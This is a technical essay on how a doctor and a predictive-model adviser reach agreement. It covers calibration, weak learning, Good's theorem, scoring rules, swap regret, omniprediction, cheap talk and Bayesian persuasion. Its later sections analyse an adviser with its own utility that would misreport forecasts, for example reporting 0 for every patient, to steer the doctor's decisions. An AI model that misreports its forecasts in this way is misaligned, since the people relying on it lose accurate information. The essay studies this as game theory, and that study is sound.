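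Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner proved in 2023 that agreement implies accuracy under a condition of this type. In the simplest case, agreement is exact and common knowledge. The doctor's forecast is the same whatever she has seen, so her finding is worth nothing beyond what the conversation has already made public, and the same is true of the adviser's. If the two findings are substitutes, learning the adviser's can't make hers more valuable, so hers is still worth nothing and pooling them would not change the forecast. This argument requires the findings to remain substitutes after the conversation has ruled out some possibilities. Kong and Schoenebeck obtained a related result for findings that are independent of each other once the true state is known, such as two tests whose errors are unrelated.

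In the 2025 paper, Collina and colleagues use a weaker condition, which they call weak learning. It concerns three collections of forecasting rules: those the doctor can apply to her own findings, those the adviser can apply to its own, and joint rules that use both sets of findings. The condition requires that in any population where some joint rule has a lower squared error than forecasting the average for everyone, some rule available to one party alone does too. That rule may be only slightly better than the average, however good the joint rule is.

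Suppose neither party can improve the current forecasts with its own rules, even within a group of patients who received the same forecast. If a joint rule did better than 0.3 for the patients who received that forecast, then by weak learning, one party would have a rule of its own that also did better, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument applies to every other forecast, so no joint rule does better overall. The paper shows that calibrated parties, each competing with its own rules, get close to this state within a limited number of rounds, and that later messages do not raise the squared error.

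The hidden bits fail the condition if the collection of joint rules includes "ill if the sum is odd", because no rule based on one bit beats the average. Linear rules with bounded coefficients satisfy the condition. A linear joint rule adds a score from the doctor's findings to a score from the adviser's. A total score that beats the average must be correlated with illness, so at least one party's score must be too. That score, suitably scaled down, beats the average on its own.

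One consequence is that, under any prior, two Bayesians' agreed forecast is guaranteed to be about as accurate as the best linear rule on all their findings combined. This also holds for the hidden bits, but only because the best linear forecast there is 1/2. The guarantee is more useful the better a linear rule predicts the illness in question.

The paper also shows that combining the two parties' initial forecasts can't always replace a conversation between them. In one of its examples, the best rules for each party and for both together are all linear, yet no formula that combines the initial forecasts, such as a weighted average of the doctor's and the adviser's, comes close to the best joint rule.

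A version for actions replaces joint rules with joint policies, which choose an action based on all the findings. Each party's forecasts must be unbiased over the cases that lead to the same best action, and also over the cases in which a given policy based on that party's own findings would have chosen a particular action. Under a similar weak-learning condition, the agreed actions do about as well as the best joint policy in the collection. The required communication grows polynomially with the number of outcomes and actions, so the constant bound of 151 does not apply to this stronger result.

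### How low the agreed utility can be

In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) measure what agreement can miss. Two parties with the same utility function each make an observation and exchange messages, and a third party who sees only the messages takes the action. Let CC be the smallest number of bits a protocol could use and still lead to a good decision.

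One construction extends the hidden bits to random numbers from 0 to 1,023, one for each party. The action is to name their sum, counting from 0 again after 1,023. A correct answer has utility 0.99, or 1 if the answer is 0. Whatever number a party holds, all 1,024 answers are equally likely, so both name 0 for its slightly higher utility. They agree immediately, and repeating their answers doesn't change their minds, but their expected utility is only 1/1,024. Sending both numbers would take 20 bits and guarantee a utility of at least 0.99. In general, parties can agree immediately and still have an expected utility of no more than 2^(−CC/2), which is about 0.001 for 20 bits.

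Agreement can also be temporary. In the version that Bedaywi and colleagues study, both parties name their best actions at the same time. Suppose a harmless condition turns two tests positive, while the illness usually turns only one positive. The doctor sees one test and the adviser sees the other. Of 70 equally likely patients,

- 40 have two negative tests, and none of them is ill,
- 20 have one positive test, 10 on each side, and 12 of them are ill, 6 on each side, and
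- 10 have two positive tests, and 1 of them is ill.

A party with a positive result puts the probability of illness at 7/20 and wants to treat. A party with a negative result puts it at 6/50 and wants to wait. If both tests are positive, both parties say "treat". But each then learns that the other's test was positive, which lowers the probability to 0.1, and both switch to waiting. If they had stopped at their first agreement, the doctor would have lost 0.1.

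Lasting agreement excludes this. The parties are in lasting agreement on an action if each would judge it best given any observation that party could still have made, so naming the action again reveals nothing. If utilities are never negative, lasting agreement guarantees an expected utility of at least α · 2^(−CC/2), where α is the expected utility that a protocol with CC bits could achieve. The proof compares the agreed action with that protocol, which has N ≤ 2^CC possible transcripts. The protocol sorts the pairs of observations into N groups, each containing every pairing of one set of the doctor's observations with one set of the adviser's.

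1. Let U be the expected utility of the agreed action. For each group j, let x_j be the part of U that comes from the doctor's observations in that group, whatever the adviser has seen, and let y_j be the part that comes from the adviser's observations in it, whatever the doctor has seen.
2. For each of her observations, the doctor finds the agreed action at least as good as the one the protocol chooses for group j. The group therefore contributes at most x_j to α. By the same reasoning for the adviser, it contributes at most y_j, and so at most √(x_j · y_j).
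3. Summing over the groups, α ≤ Σ √(x_j · y_j) ≤ √N · √(Σ x_j · y_j), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
4. The groups cover each pair of observations exactly once, so Σ x_j · y_j = U². Hence U ≥ α/√N.

If two bits would be enough for an expected utility of 0.9, lasting agreement guarantees at least 0.45. If twenty bits are needed, it guarantees only about 0.0009. A tolerance of ε in the definition lowers the guarantee by ε√N. At ε = 0.1, this leaves a guarantee of 0.25 in the two-bit case and none in the twenty-bit case.

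Lasting agreement can also take many rounds. Bedaywi and colleagues construct cases in which a small, fixed number of bits is enough for a good decision, but lasting agreement takes a number of rounds proportional to n, the number of different observations a party could make. If n is a million, a party could instead report its observation in 20 bits. This is compatible with the bound of 151 messages, which limits only how long the parties take to first agree, to within ε and with probability 1 − δ.

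The same authors prove that, under weak learning, the number of bits needed for any fixed target utility does not grow with n. So when the conditions that make agreement reliable hold, some short protocol would have worked anyway. Their algorithm searches for such a protocol directly and finds one whose utility falls short of the target by at most a chosen amount s. With m possible actions, it uses on the order of 2^CC · min(m, 2^CC)/s² bits. For two actions, two necessary bits (CC = 2) and a shortfall of 0.1, this is about 800, up to a constant factor. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, an efficient method that must lead to perfect decisions cannot avoid some exponential growth in CC.

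A doctor and a predictive model could rarely use this algorithm as it stands. It needs the joint distribution of their observations in advance, and its running time grows polynomially with n, which is above a billion for thirty yes-or-no findings. The calibrated protocols need neither a known distribution nor a list of every possible observation, but without a condition such as weak learning, they can stop at an action that the parties would have changed if they had known one more fact. When the doctor suspects that her findings matter only in combination with the model's, she should ask for its observations as well as its recommendation.

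## Agreement protocols when the adviser has its own utility

Suppose the adviser goes back to its own threshold of 0.5, the doctor keeps hers at 0.2, and both report honestly. Whether she gains from the conversation now depends on whether the adviser reports a forecast or a recommendation. An honest forecast doesn't depend on the adviser's utilities, so she can combine it with her own utilities. A recommendation depends on both the adviser's forecast and its utilities, so she has to work out how much of it reflects the forecast.

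### The value of an honest forecast

Forecast exchange does not depend on either party's utilities, so the limits on the number of messages still hold. The doctor then takes the best action under her own updated forecast.

A theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967 implies that the decision maker cannot expect to lose by hearing the adviser's message before she acts. Let a be the action she would take without the message, and let b(m) be her best action after hearing message m.

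1. For every message m, E[u(b(m), y) | m] ≥ E[u(a, y) | m], because b(m) is her best action given m and a is still available.
2. Averaging both sides over the messages, each weighted by its probability, gives E[u(b(m), y)] ≥ E[u(a, y)].

She expects a strict gain if there is any chance that a message will make another action better than a. The proof does not use the adviser's utilities. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version of the theorem in the 1920s.

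Skyrms also gives a version in which the doctor need not be able to say what she has learned. Her expected utility from her best action is the larger of 0.8 and 1 − p. As p rises, this falls until p = 0.2 and then stays flat, so it is a convex function of p, and its average over several forecasts is never below its value at the average forecast. She therefore needs only to trust her future forecast, meaning that if she learned it would be p, she would put the probability of illness at p now. This is useful when the adviser is a predictive model whose reasoning she can't follow.

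The theorem is about averages, so an honest forecast can still mislead her about a particular patient. The theorem also assumes that she updates her own forecast instead of replacing it with the adviser's. If her examination already separates patients at 0.05 from patients at 0.55, she would do worse by adopting the forecast of a calibrated adviser who gives everyone 0.3.

Skyrms lists further assumptions. The information must be free, and obtaining it must not change the situation, as it does in a film he recalls in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it. The doctor must also be certain that she will update correctly and then choose her best action. Finally, the theorem needs a decision theory in which her choice is not evidence about the patient. It fails in Richard Jeffrey's theory, which values an action by how good the news of having chosen it would be. Someone who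 follows that theory may refuse free information because she foresees that, whatever she learned, she would then make a choice that counts as bad news. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion, as usually stated, false and examines the proof's assumptions.

The doctor doesn't have to be a perfect Bayesian. Suppose both parties are exactly conversation calibrated, meaning that their forecasts are right on average across cases with the same last two messages. Then for the patients to whom she gave a probability of 0.4 after the adviser gave 0.6, no single action does better on average than the one that is best for her at 0.4. Acting on her reply is therefore at least as good, on average, as acting on the adviser's message. The same reasoning applies when the adviser replies, so the average payoff from acting on the latest forecast never falls during the conversation,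 for any utility function.

This argument applies only when there are two outcomes. With more than two, Collina and colleagues require only that the parties be calibrated for each outcome separately. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues prove in *U-Calibration* (2023) that forecasts can meet that standard and still leave some users much worse off than if they had always acted on the overall frequencies of the outcomes.

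The adviser has no similar protection, which can give it a reason not to be honest. In the earlier clinic with 90 patients, suppose only the adviser sees the first test. If it says nothing, the doctor waits with everyone, and the adviser's utilities add up to 81. If it reports its forecasts, the doctor gains by treating the 30 patients at 0.3, but the adviser's total falls to 60 + 30 × 0.5 = 75.

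### A more accurate forecast that is worth less

If the doctor has to choose between two honest forecasters, picking the one with the lower squared error can be a mistake, even if both are perfectly calibrated.

- Forecast A is 0.1 for half of the patients and 0.5 for the other half.
- Forecast B is 0.2 for 87.5 percent of the patients and 1 for the rest.

A calibrated forecast of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). This averages (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17 for A and 0.875 × 0.16 = 0.14 for B. Forecasting 0.3 for everyone would give an error of 0.21, so B removes nearly twice as much error as A.

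B is worthless to the doctor. Without a forecast, she treats everyone, for an average utility of 0.8. B leaves that average unchanged, because she is indifferent when the forecast is 0.2 and treats when it is 1. A raises it to 0.85, because she waits with the half of patients whose forecast is 0.1 and gets an average utility of 0.9 from them.

The adviser ranks A and B in the opposite order. Without a forecast, it would wait with everyone, for an average utility of 0.7. Under A, it would still wait at 0.1 and be indifferent at 0.5, so it gains nothing. Under B, it would treat the patients who are certainly ill and gain 0.5 on each of them, or 0.0625 on average. The table gives the gains for other thresholds, with utilities of the same form.

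| Threshold | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 (doctor) | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0875 |
| 0.5 (adviser) | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.025 |

Forecast A is worth more at thresholds between 0.1 and 1/3, and forecast B is worth more at thresholds between 1/3 and 1. If the adviser honestly recommended B as the better forecast, it would be right that B is better for its own decisions and has lower squared error, but the doctor would lose 0.05 per patient by agreeing.

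Sometimes one forecast is at least as useful as another to everybody. Suppose someone could produce B from A without looking at the patients, by merging some of A's values or scrambling them at random. Then someone who had A would learn nothing more from B, and by Good's theorem someone who had B could not expect to lose by learning A. A would be at least as useful as B under any utility function. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved the converse, that if one forecast is at least as useful as another to everyone, the other can be produced from it in this way. Here A is better at one threshold and B at another, so neither can be produced from the other.

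### Squared error as an average over thresholds

*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) gives a method of comparing forecasters that includes all proper scoring rules and all simple choices between two actions as special cases. The method shows how squared error relates to payoffs when many people act on the same forecast p, with thresholds c spread evenly from 0 to 1 and utilities like those of the doctor and the adviser.

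If the patient is ill, everyone with a threshold below p treats, which is right. Those with thresholds above p wait, and each loses 1 − c compared with treating. Averaged over everyone, the loss is

∫ (1 − c) dc from p to 1 = (1 − p)²/2.

If the patient is well, those with thresholds below p treat needlessly, and each loses the burden c. The average loss is

∫ c dc from 0 to p = p²/2.

In both cases, a forecast's squared error is twice what people with evenly spread thresholds lose, on average, by relying on it instead of knowing the diagnosis. B has the lower squared error because its gain averages 0.035 over all thresholds, against 0.02 for A. But the doctor has only one threshold, where B's gain is zero.

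Other proper scoring rules give the thresholds different weights. The logarithmic score, which penalises a forecast p by −ln p if the patient is ill and −ln(1 − p) if not, gives threshold c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)). A threshold of 0.005 then counts about fifty times as much as one of 0.5. This suits a doctor who screens for rare and dangerous illnesses better than equal weighting would.

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, concludes that the right scoring rule for a person depends on the decisions she expects to face. Someone who assigns rain a probability of 0.3 may not yet know whether she will have to decide about carrying an umbrella, driving instead of walking, or accepting a bet. She can value her forecast by averaging over these decisions, and the result is a proper scoring rule.

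This also explains why some natural measures of error are unsuitable. In Levinstein's example, someone draws a ball at random from an urn containing one red, one green and one blue ball. Suppose we measure error by adding up the absolute differences between the probabilities and the truth. Whichever ball comes out, a person who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has an error of 4/3, while a person who gives each colour 0 has an error of only 1. No weighting of thresholds could produce a measure that rewards reporting 0 for every colour.

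When forecasts are not calibrated, they can score better than a constant forecast and still lead someone who trusts them to do worse than someone who ignores them. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, an event occurs half the time, and a forecaster who always announces 0 or 1 is right in 80 percent of cases. The forecaster's squared error is 0.2, against 0.25 for a constant forecast of 1/2. Each time, a bettor must bet for or against the event. A bet on the event gains 0.9 if it occurs and loses 0.1 if it does not, while a bet against it loses 0.9 if it occurs and gains 0.1 if it does not. A bettor who trusts the forecaster gets an average utility of 0.3, but would get 0.4 by always betting on the event.

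Good's theorem still holds here, because the loss comes from taking the forecasts at face value. A bettor who knew the forecaster's record would treat a forecast of 0 as a probability of 0.2 and a forecast of 1 as 0.8, bet on the event in both cases, and average 0.4. A user without the record can't make this correction. Changing the scoring rule doesn't help. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for any bounded proper scoring rule, a forecaster can score as well as the constant forecast while some users do substantially worse by following that forecaster.

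### An exchange of recommendations that never ends

Exchanging actions causes more trouble than exchanging probabilities. Collina and colleagues define the messages using one utility function that both parties know, so their theorems do not cover an adviser who recommends the action that is best under its own utility function. The results below about recommendations are derived from their definitions and are not published theorems.

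Suppose it is common knowledge that both forecasts are 0.3 and that the threshold for treating is 0.2 for the doctor and 0.5 for the adviser. The adviser recommends waiting, and the doctor replies that she would treat. Each could have predicted the other's message, so neither forecast changes and both repeat their messages. The adviser would lose 0.2 by treating, so with any tolerance ε below 0.2 it never accepts her answer and the exchange never ends.

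The argument that limited the length of the conversation relied on each disagreeing reply raising average utility. If the adviser has its own utility function, each reply raises only the speaker's utility. When the doctor replaces "wait" with "treat", the expected utility of the proposed action rises by 0.1 for her and falls by 0.2 for the adviser. The adviser's next message reverses both changes. No other measure of progress could replace utility, because every two messages restore the original proposal.

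Raising the tolerance is a poor solution. Between the thresholds, the two parties' losses from giving way always add up to 0.3, so both can be within ε only if ε is at least 0.15. If shared forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, the 30 percent of conversations about patients between the thresholds never end. Ensuring that every conversation ends would require ε = 0.3, and the doctor would then have to accept losses of almost 0.3, as much as she could lose by always deferring to the adviser.

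A better solution is to stop when the messages no longer add information. Bayesians who share a common prior over finitely many possibilities and know each other's utilities must eventually send two messages in a row that add nothing, and after that no later message will add anything. The doctor can then end the conversation and take the action that is best by her own forecast. By Good's theorem, she expects to do at least as well as if she had never asked, even though the adviser still disagrees.

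### What a recommendation reveals

If the doctor knows the adviser's threshold, she can learn something from its recommendation, but she may learn less than she would from an adviser with the same threshold as hers. Suppose she has no findings of her own, and the adviser's forecast is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.35 or 0.75.

| Adviser's forecast | Recommendation if its threshold is 0.2 | Recommendation if its threshold is 0.5 |
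|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Wait | Wait |
| 0.35 | Treat | Wait |
| 0.75 | Treat | Treat |

The average forecast is 0.4, so without advice she treats and gets a utility of 0.8. If the adviser shares her threshold, the adviser says "wait" only when the probability is 0.1, and waiting then gives her a utility of 0.9. This happens a third of the time, so she gains 0.033 on average. She would gain no more from hearing the forecast itself.

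If the adviser's threshold is 0.5, she learns from "wait" only that its forecast is 0.1 or 0.35. These average 0.225, which is above her threshold of 0.2, so she treats anyway. She also treats when the adviser recommends treating, so the advice is worth nothing to her. If she obeyed the advice instead of interpreting it, she would lose 0.025 whenever the adviser said "wait", or about 0.017 on average. The adviser's forecast itself would still be worth 0.033 to her.

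A recommendation to wait helps her only if the forecasts that lead to it average less than 0.2. If the middle forecast were 0.25 instead of 0.35, the average would be 0.175. She would then follow the advice and gain 0.017 on average, half of what an adviser with her own threshold would give her. She can agree with a recommendation to treat without further calculation, because this adviser is more reluctant to treat than she is and recommends it only when the probability is above 0.5. To judge a recommendation to wait, she needs to know how often the adviser's forecast lies between the two thresholds.

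When the doctor has findings of her own, an adviser with a different threshold can be more useful than one who shares hers. In the earlier clinic with 40 patients, an adviser with the doctor's threshold always recommended treating, so she learned nothing. An adviser with a threshold of 0.5 recommends treating after a high blood test, when its forecast is 0.6, and waiting after a low one, when its forecast is 0.25. She can therefore infer the test result from the recommendation. She now waits with the ten patients who have a normal examination and a low blood test, and gains 0.1 on each.

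Ten other patients in that clinic have an abnormal examination and a low blood test result. Once the doctor and the adviser know both results, the probability of illness is 0.4. At that probability the doctor treats and the adviser recommends waiting, so they never agree on what to do, even though they have pooled all their information. The doctor agreed at once with the adviser who shared her threshold, but those two pooled no information.

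The doctor can avoid the problem by asking what the adviser would recommend to someone with her threshold of 0.2. She then gets the advice it would give if it shared her utilities. She can also ask for the threshold at which its recommendation would change, which equals its forecast.

### Forecasts for users with different utilities

A published forecast has many users, and the forecaster usually knows none of their utilities. Researchers have therefore looked for forecasts that any user can safely treat as correct, whatever her utilities are. The guarantees for such forecasts differ in what they compare a user's results with. None of them makes users agree on what to do, because each user's results are measured by her own utilities.

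The simplest approach is to extend decision calibration from one utility function to a list of them. For each user on the list and each action, the forecasts must then be unbiased over the cases in which that user would take that action. The guarantee does not cover users who are not on the list. For example, the earlier forecasts were 0.3 for one hundred patients, of whom 50 were ill, and 0.5 for another hundred, of whom 30 were ill. They were decision calibrated for the doctor, who treats everyone, but a user with a threshold of 0.4 would wait with the first hundred and treat the second, for a total utility of 110. Treating everyone or waiting with everyone would have given that user 120.

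The number of patients needed grows slowly as users are added to the list. Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret*, note that standard methods for meeting N conditions at once over T cases have a total error that grows like √(T ln N). With two actions and two outcomes, going from one user to a million multiplies the number of patients needed for a given average error by about eleven.

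With two outcomes, putting every possible threshold on the list amounts to requiring full calibration, because forecasts that are unbiased over all cases above 0.3 and over all cases above 0.31 must also be unbiased over the cases in between. Full calibration protects everyone, but it is slow to achieve. In the hardest setting, where outcomes need not follow any pattern, the classical method has a total calibration error of order T^(2/3) over T forecasts. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a proof that no method can do better than about T^0.528.

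### U-calibration

Kleinberg and colleagues show that a forecaster can protect all users more easily. A user's regret is how much less she gets from following the forecasts than she would have got from the best single action for all T cases, chosen in hindsight. The U-calibration error is the largest regret of any user whose utilities lie within a fixed range.

Calibration error can exaggerate the harm to users. Suppose half of all patients are ill and the forecast is 1/2 for everyone, which is perfectly calibrated. The forecaster then raises the forecast slightly for each ill patient and lowers it slightly for each healthy one, by a different amount for each patient. Every forecast has moved towards the truth, so no user does worse. But each forecast value now occurs only once, with an outcome of 0 or 1, so the calibration error rises from zero to about half the number of patients.

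With two outcomes, threshold decisions are enough to bound the U-calibration error. Any user's regret is a weighted sum of the regrets of users who choose between two actions using a single threshold, and the largest regret of any user is at most twice the largest regret among these threshold users. Kleinberg and colleagues also give a randomised forecasting method whose expected U-calibration error is of order √T. In general, a forecaster who knew a user's utilities in advance could not guarantee a better rate.

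Some users, however, could have regret much lower than √T. The doctor described earlier who could choose any dose can keep her total regret to about ln T by setting each dose to the average outcome so far. Frongillo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration*, show that the earlier methods don't give such users this lower regret because they add too much random noise at the start. If none of 10,000 patients were ill, Kleinberg and colleagues' method would still be expected to announce that illness was certain for at least 11 or 12 of the first hundred or so.

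Frongillo and colleagues add the noise to the forecasts themselves and reduce it as cases accumulate. With a fixed number of outcomes, their method keeps total regret over T cases to about √T for every user with bounded utilities, and to about ln T for users whose losses change smoothly with the forecast. For 10,000 patients, ignoring constant factors, the average regret per patient is 0.01 for a user who must choose between treating and waiting and about 0.001 for one who adjusts a dose.

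However, the best single action is a weak standard. An adviser who gave everybody the correct overall frequency of 0.3 would have zero U-calibration error, and the doctor would treat everyone.

### Swap regret

A stricter standard is whether the user could have done better by consistently replacing one action with another, such as giving a half dose every time she had chosen to wait. Her swap regret is the most she could have gained from such replacements. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (Roth and Shi, 2024) aims to keep swap regret low for everyone who acts as if the forecasts were correct, whatever their utilities.

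With only two actions, this adds little to U-calibration. The doctor can replace "wait" with "treat", which means treating everyone, or "treat" with "wait", which means treating no one. If neither change would have helped her, no other replacement would. The difference begins with three actions. Suppose the doctor can also give the half dose described earlier, with utility 0.9 if the patient is well and 0.6 if ill.

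| Patients | Forecast | Actually ill | Wait | Half dose | Treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 20 | 80 | 84 | 80 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 90 | 10 | 63 | 80 |

The doctor waits on the first hundred patients and treats the second hundred, for a total utility of 160. No single action for all 200 patients would have given a higher total, so her regret in the sense of U-calibration is zero. But giving the half dose whenever she waited would have raised the total to 164.

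Rivkin and colleagues build on an earlier result that a user's swap regret is at most 2L times the bias of the forecasts, summed over the regions in which each action is best. The reasoning is the same as for the 2Lε bound, with the bias in place of the gap between two forecasts. The forecaster doesn't know where any user's regions lie, so the difficulty is to be unbiased over every region a user might have.

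With three outcomes, a forecast is a point in a flat triangle, and each action's region is a polygon. The regions of a user with k actions fill the triangle, and a forecaster can cut them into a number of smaller triangles proportional to k. The forecaster therefore only needs to be nearly unbiased over every triangle that could arise on a fine grid of possible forecasts, and there are few enough of these for a computer to check them all. The resulting swap regret is of order √(kT), up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was about k · T^(5/8) and needed a running time exponential in T.

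This method becomes less effective with more outcomes, because the number of pieces needed to build a region grows exponentially with the dimension of the forecast. Rivkin and colleagues handle forecasts of high dimension d by instead controlling the total bias over every way of dividing the forecasts into regions. Swap regret is then of order dL√(kT ln T), but the forecaster must know the largest number of actions any user has, and the computation takes much longer. Roth and Shi's earlier bound in this setting grew like T^(2/3) and held only for users who choose somewhat at random, favoring better actions.

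Frongillo and colleagues credit Hu and Wu with a method, published in 2024, that keeps swap regret to about √T for all users when there are two outcomes, however many actions the users have. Rivkin and colleagues give evidence that this is impossible with more outcomes. They construct a user who has very many actions and whose swap regret is low only if the forecasts have low calibration error. A bound that didn't depend on the number of actions would therefore also solve a long-standing problem about calibration.

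### Omniprediction

The standards so far leave out what is known about individual patients. A forecast can have no swap regret for any user and still be less useful than a simple rule such as "treat if the blood test is high". Omniprediction, which Gopalan and colleagues introduced in 2022, requires acting on the forecast to do about as well as the best such rule in a given collection, for every utility function in a given class.

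For a doctor who chooses between treating and waiting, it is enough that the forecasts are unbiased over the patients she would treat and over those she would not, and, for each rule in the collection, over the patients it would treat and over those it would not. The proof compares her decisions with those of any one of these rules.

1. By the first test, her actions bring the average utility that the forecasts predict for them.
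2. For each patient, the forecast predicts at least as much utility from her action as from the rule's, because she takes the best action for that forecast.
3. By the second test, the rule's actions also bring the average utility that the forecasts predict for them. So the rule can't do better than she does.

To cover every threshold, the first test must hold at each one. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) reduces omniprediction in general to these two kinds of test.

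Earlier methods reached omniprediction through multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of a collection of groups. This condition is stronger than the proof requires, because the second test lets errors at different forecasts cancel out within a group, while multicalibration forbids errors at each forecast separately. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, prove that multicalibration is strictly harder, so methods that rely on it use more data than necessary. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* shows that multicalibration needs about 1/ε³ cases for an error of ε, which is the best possible rate.

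Methods that avoid the detour have typically returned a complicated randomised forecaster. Two patients with identical records could then receive different forecasts, which would be hard to defend in a clinic. Gibbs and Tibshirani give a more direct method without randomisation. The 2026 paper on deterministic omniprediction shows how to turn the most data-efficient randomised forecasters into deterministic ones.

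The amount of data needed rises steeply with the number of outcomes. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) gives a method that needs about 1/ε^(k+1) cases for k possible outcomes. The table compares the number of patients needed for an average error or regret of 0.01, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Guarantee | Possible outcomes | Patients |
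|---|---|---|
| U-calibration | 2 | 10,000 |
| Low swap regret, any number of actions | 2 | 10,000 |
| Low swap regret, up to 10 actions | 3 | 100,000 |
| Full calibration, classical method | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| Omniprediction | 3 | 100,000,000 |

The last figure comes with a stronger guarantee than the others, since the forecasts must perform well against rules that use each patient's findings. For five outcomes it would be a trillion patients, more than the number of people who have ever lived. With an error of 0.1 instead of 0.01, it would be about 10,000 patients for three outcomes and a million for five.

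These guarantees are for users who act on the published forecast alone, but the doctor also examines the patient. An omnipredictor trained on blood tests can compete with every rule in its collection and still do worse than a rule that also uses her examination. To include such rules, the forecaster would need records of her findings to test against. If she can't put her findings into a form the model can use, she can still exchange forecasts with it.

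## Advisers who choose what to report

So far the adviser has reported honestly, even in the clinic with 90 patients. There, only the adviser saw the first test, and reporting its forecasts lowered its own total utility because the doctor then treated the 30 patients with a forecast of 0.3. An adviser free to report anything would report 0 for every patient. The doctor can foresee this, so she learns nothing from a report of 0. She keeps her forecast of 0.1 and waits with every patient, which gives her a total utility of 81 rather than the 84 she would have had with honest forecasts.

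The doctor believes nothing false in this case, but she lacks information that the adviser has. How much she can learn depends on whether anything constrains the adviser, such as a reporting rule it can't change later, a record she can check, or rival advisers.

### Cheap talk

Economists call messages cheap talk if they are free to send, bind nobody and can't be checked. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that an adviser whose interests differ from the doctor's then reports, in effect, only which of several ranges its observation falls in. This holds in equilibrium, where neither the adviser nor the doctor can expect to do better by changing only their own strategy.

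Suppose the ideal dose θ for a patient is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the adviser knows it. The doctor chooses a dose a and loses (a − θ)². The adviser loses (a − θ − b)², so it prefers the dose θ + b. Let b = 0.1. If the doctor believed whatever number she heard, the adviser would report θ + 0.1. If she corrected for this by subtracting 0.1, it would add 0.2, and so on, so exact numbers can't be credible.

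Two coarse messages can be. Let the adviser say "low" when θ is below some boundary m and "high" when it is above.

1. The doctor's best dose is the average of the range she has heard, which is m/2 after "low" and (1 + m)/2 after "high".
2. At θ = m, the adviser must be indifferent between these doses. If it preferred the higher one, it would also say "high" for patients just below m.
3. Its ideal dose at the boundary, m + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two doses. So m + b = (1 + 2m)/4, which gives m = 1/2 − 2b.

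When b = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3 and the doses are 0.15 and 0.65. The adviser wants a patient at the boundary to get a dose of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both of those doses.

With more messages, the same calculation applies at each boundary, so each range is 4b longer than the one below it. At b = 0.1, three ranges would not fit between 0 and 1, because the second would be more than 0.4 long and the third more than 0.8. The adviser can therefore use at most two messages. At b = 0.25, the boundary m reaches 0, so the "low" range vanishes and the adviser conveys nothing.

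| Adviser's bias b | Most messages possible | Doctor's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

With an honest adviser, the doctor's loss would be zero at any b. The adviser would benefit too if it could make the doctor believe an honest report, since its expected loss at b = 0.1 would fall from 0.041 to 0.01. At the same b, the doctor would also lose only 0.01 if she let the adviser set the dose, which is one reason to delegate.

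The table gives the best case for each bias. According to a theorem in lecture slides from Columbia University, there is also an equilibrium with each smaller number of messages. In the equilibrium with one message, the doctor ignores the adviser, so the adviser has no reason to say anything informative.

If the doctor can only treat or wait, the adviser sends whichever message makes its preferred action more likely, however many messages are available. She can then learn only whether the forecast is above or below the adviser's threshold for treating. *Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a single fully informed adviser, she can't do better even by committing in advance to a rule for acting on its reports. A forecast from an adviser that may lie is therefore worth no more to her than its recommendation, which was worth nothing in the earlier example with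 private forecasts of 0.1, 0.35 and 0.75.

### Bayesian persuasion

An adviser can gain by committing to a rule for what it will reveal before it knows the facts. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study this kind of commitment in *Bayesian Persuasion*. In their main example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant, and the law requires him to report the full result. He wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets a utility of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that probability at 0.3.

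If the prosecutor does not investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 percent of defendants. He does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, she then convicts 60, of whom 30 are innocent.

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Probability of guilt | Verdict |
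|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 30 | 30 | 0.5 | Convict |
| Exonerating | 0 | 40 | 0 | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that only 30 percent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. After each result, she and the prosecutor assign the same probability to guilt, which is correct given the evidence they share, and she takes her best action.

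The judge is right about 70 defendants, the 30 guilty ones she convicts and the 40 innocent ones she acquits. She would also have been right about 70 if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation. By Good's theorem, she could not expect to lose by looking at the evidence, but the theorem does not guarantee a gain. Here only the prosecutor gains from the investigation, even though the two agree on the probabilities.

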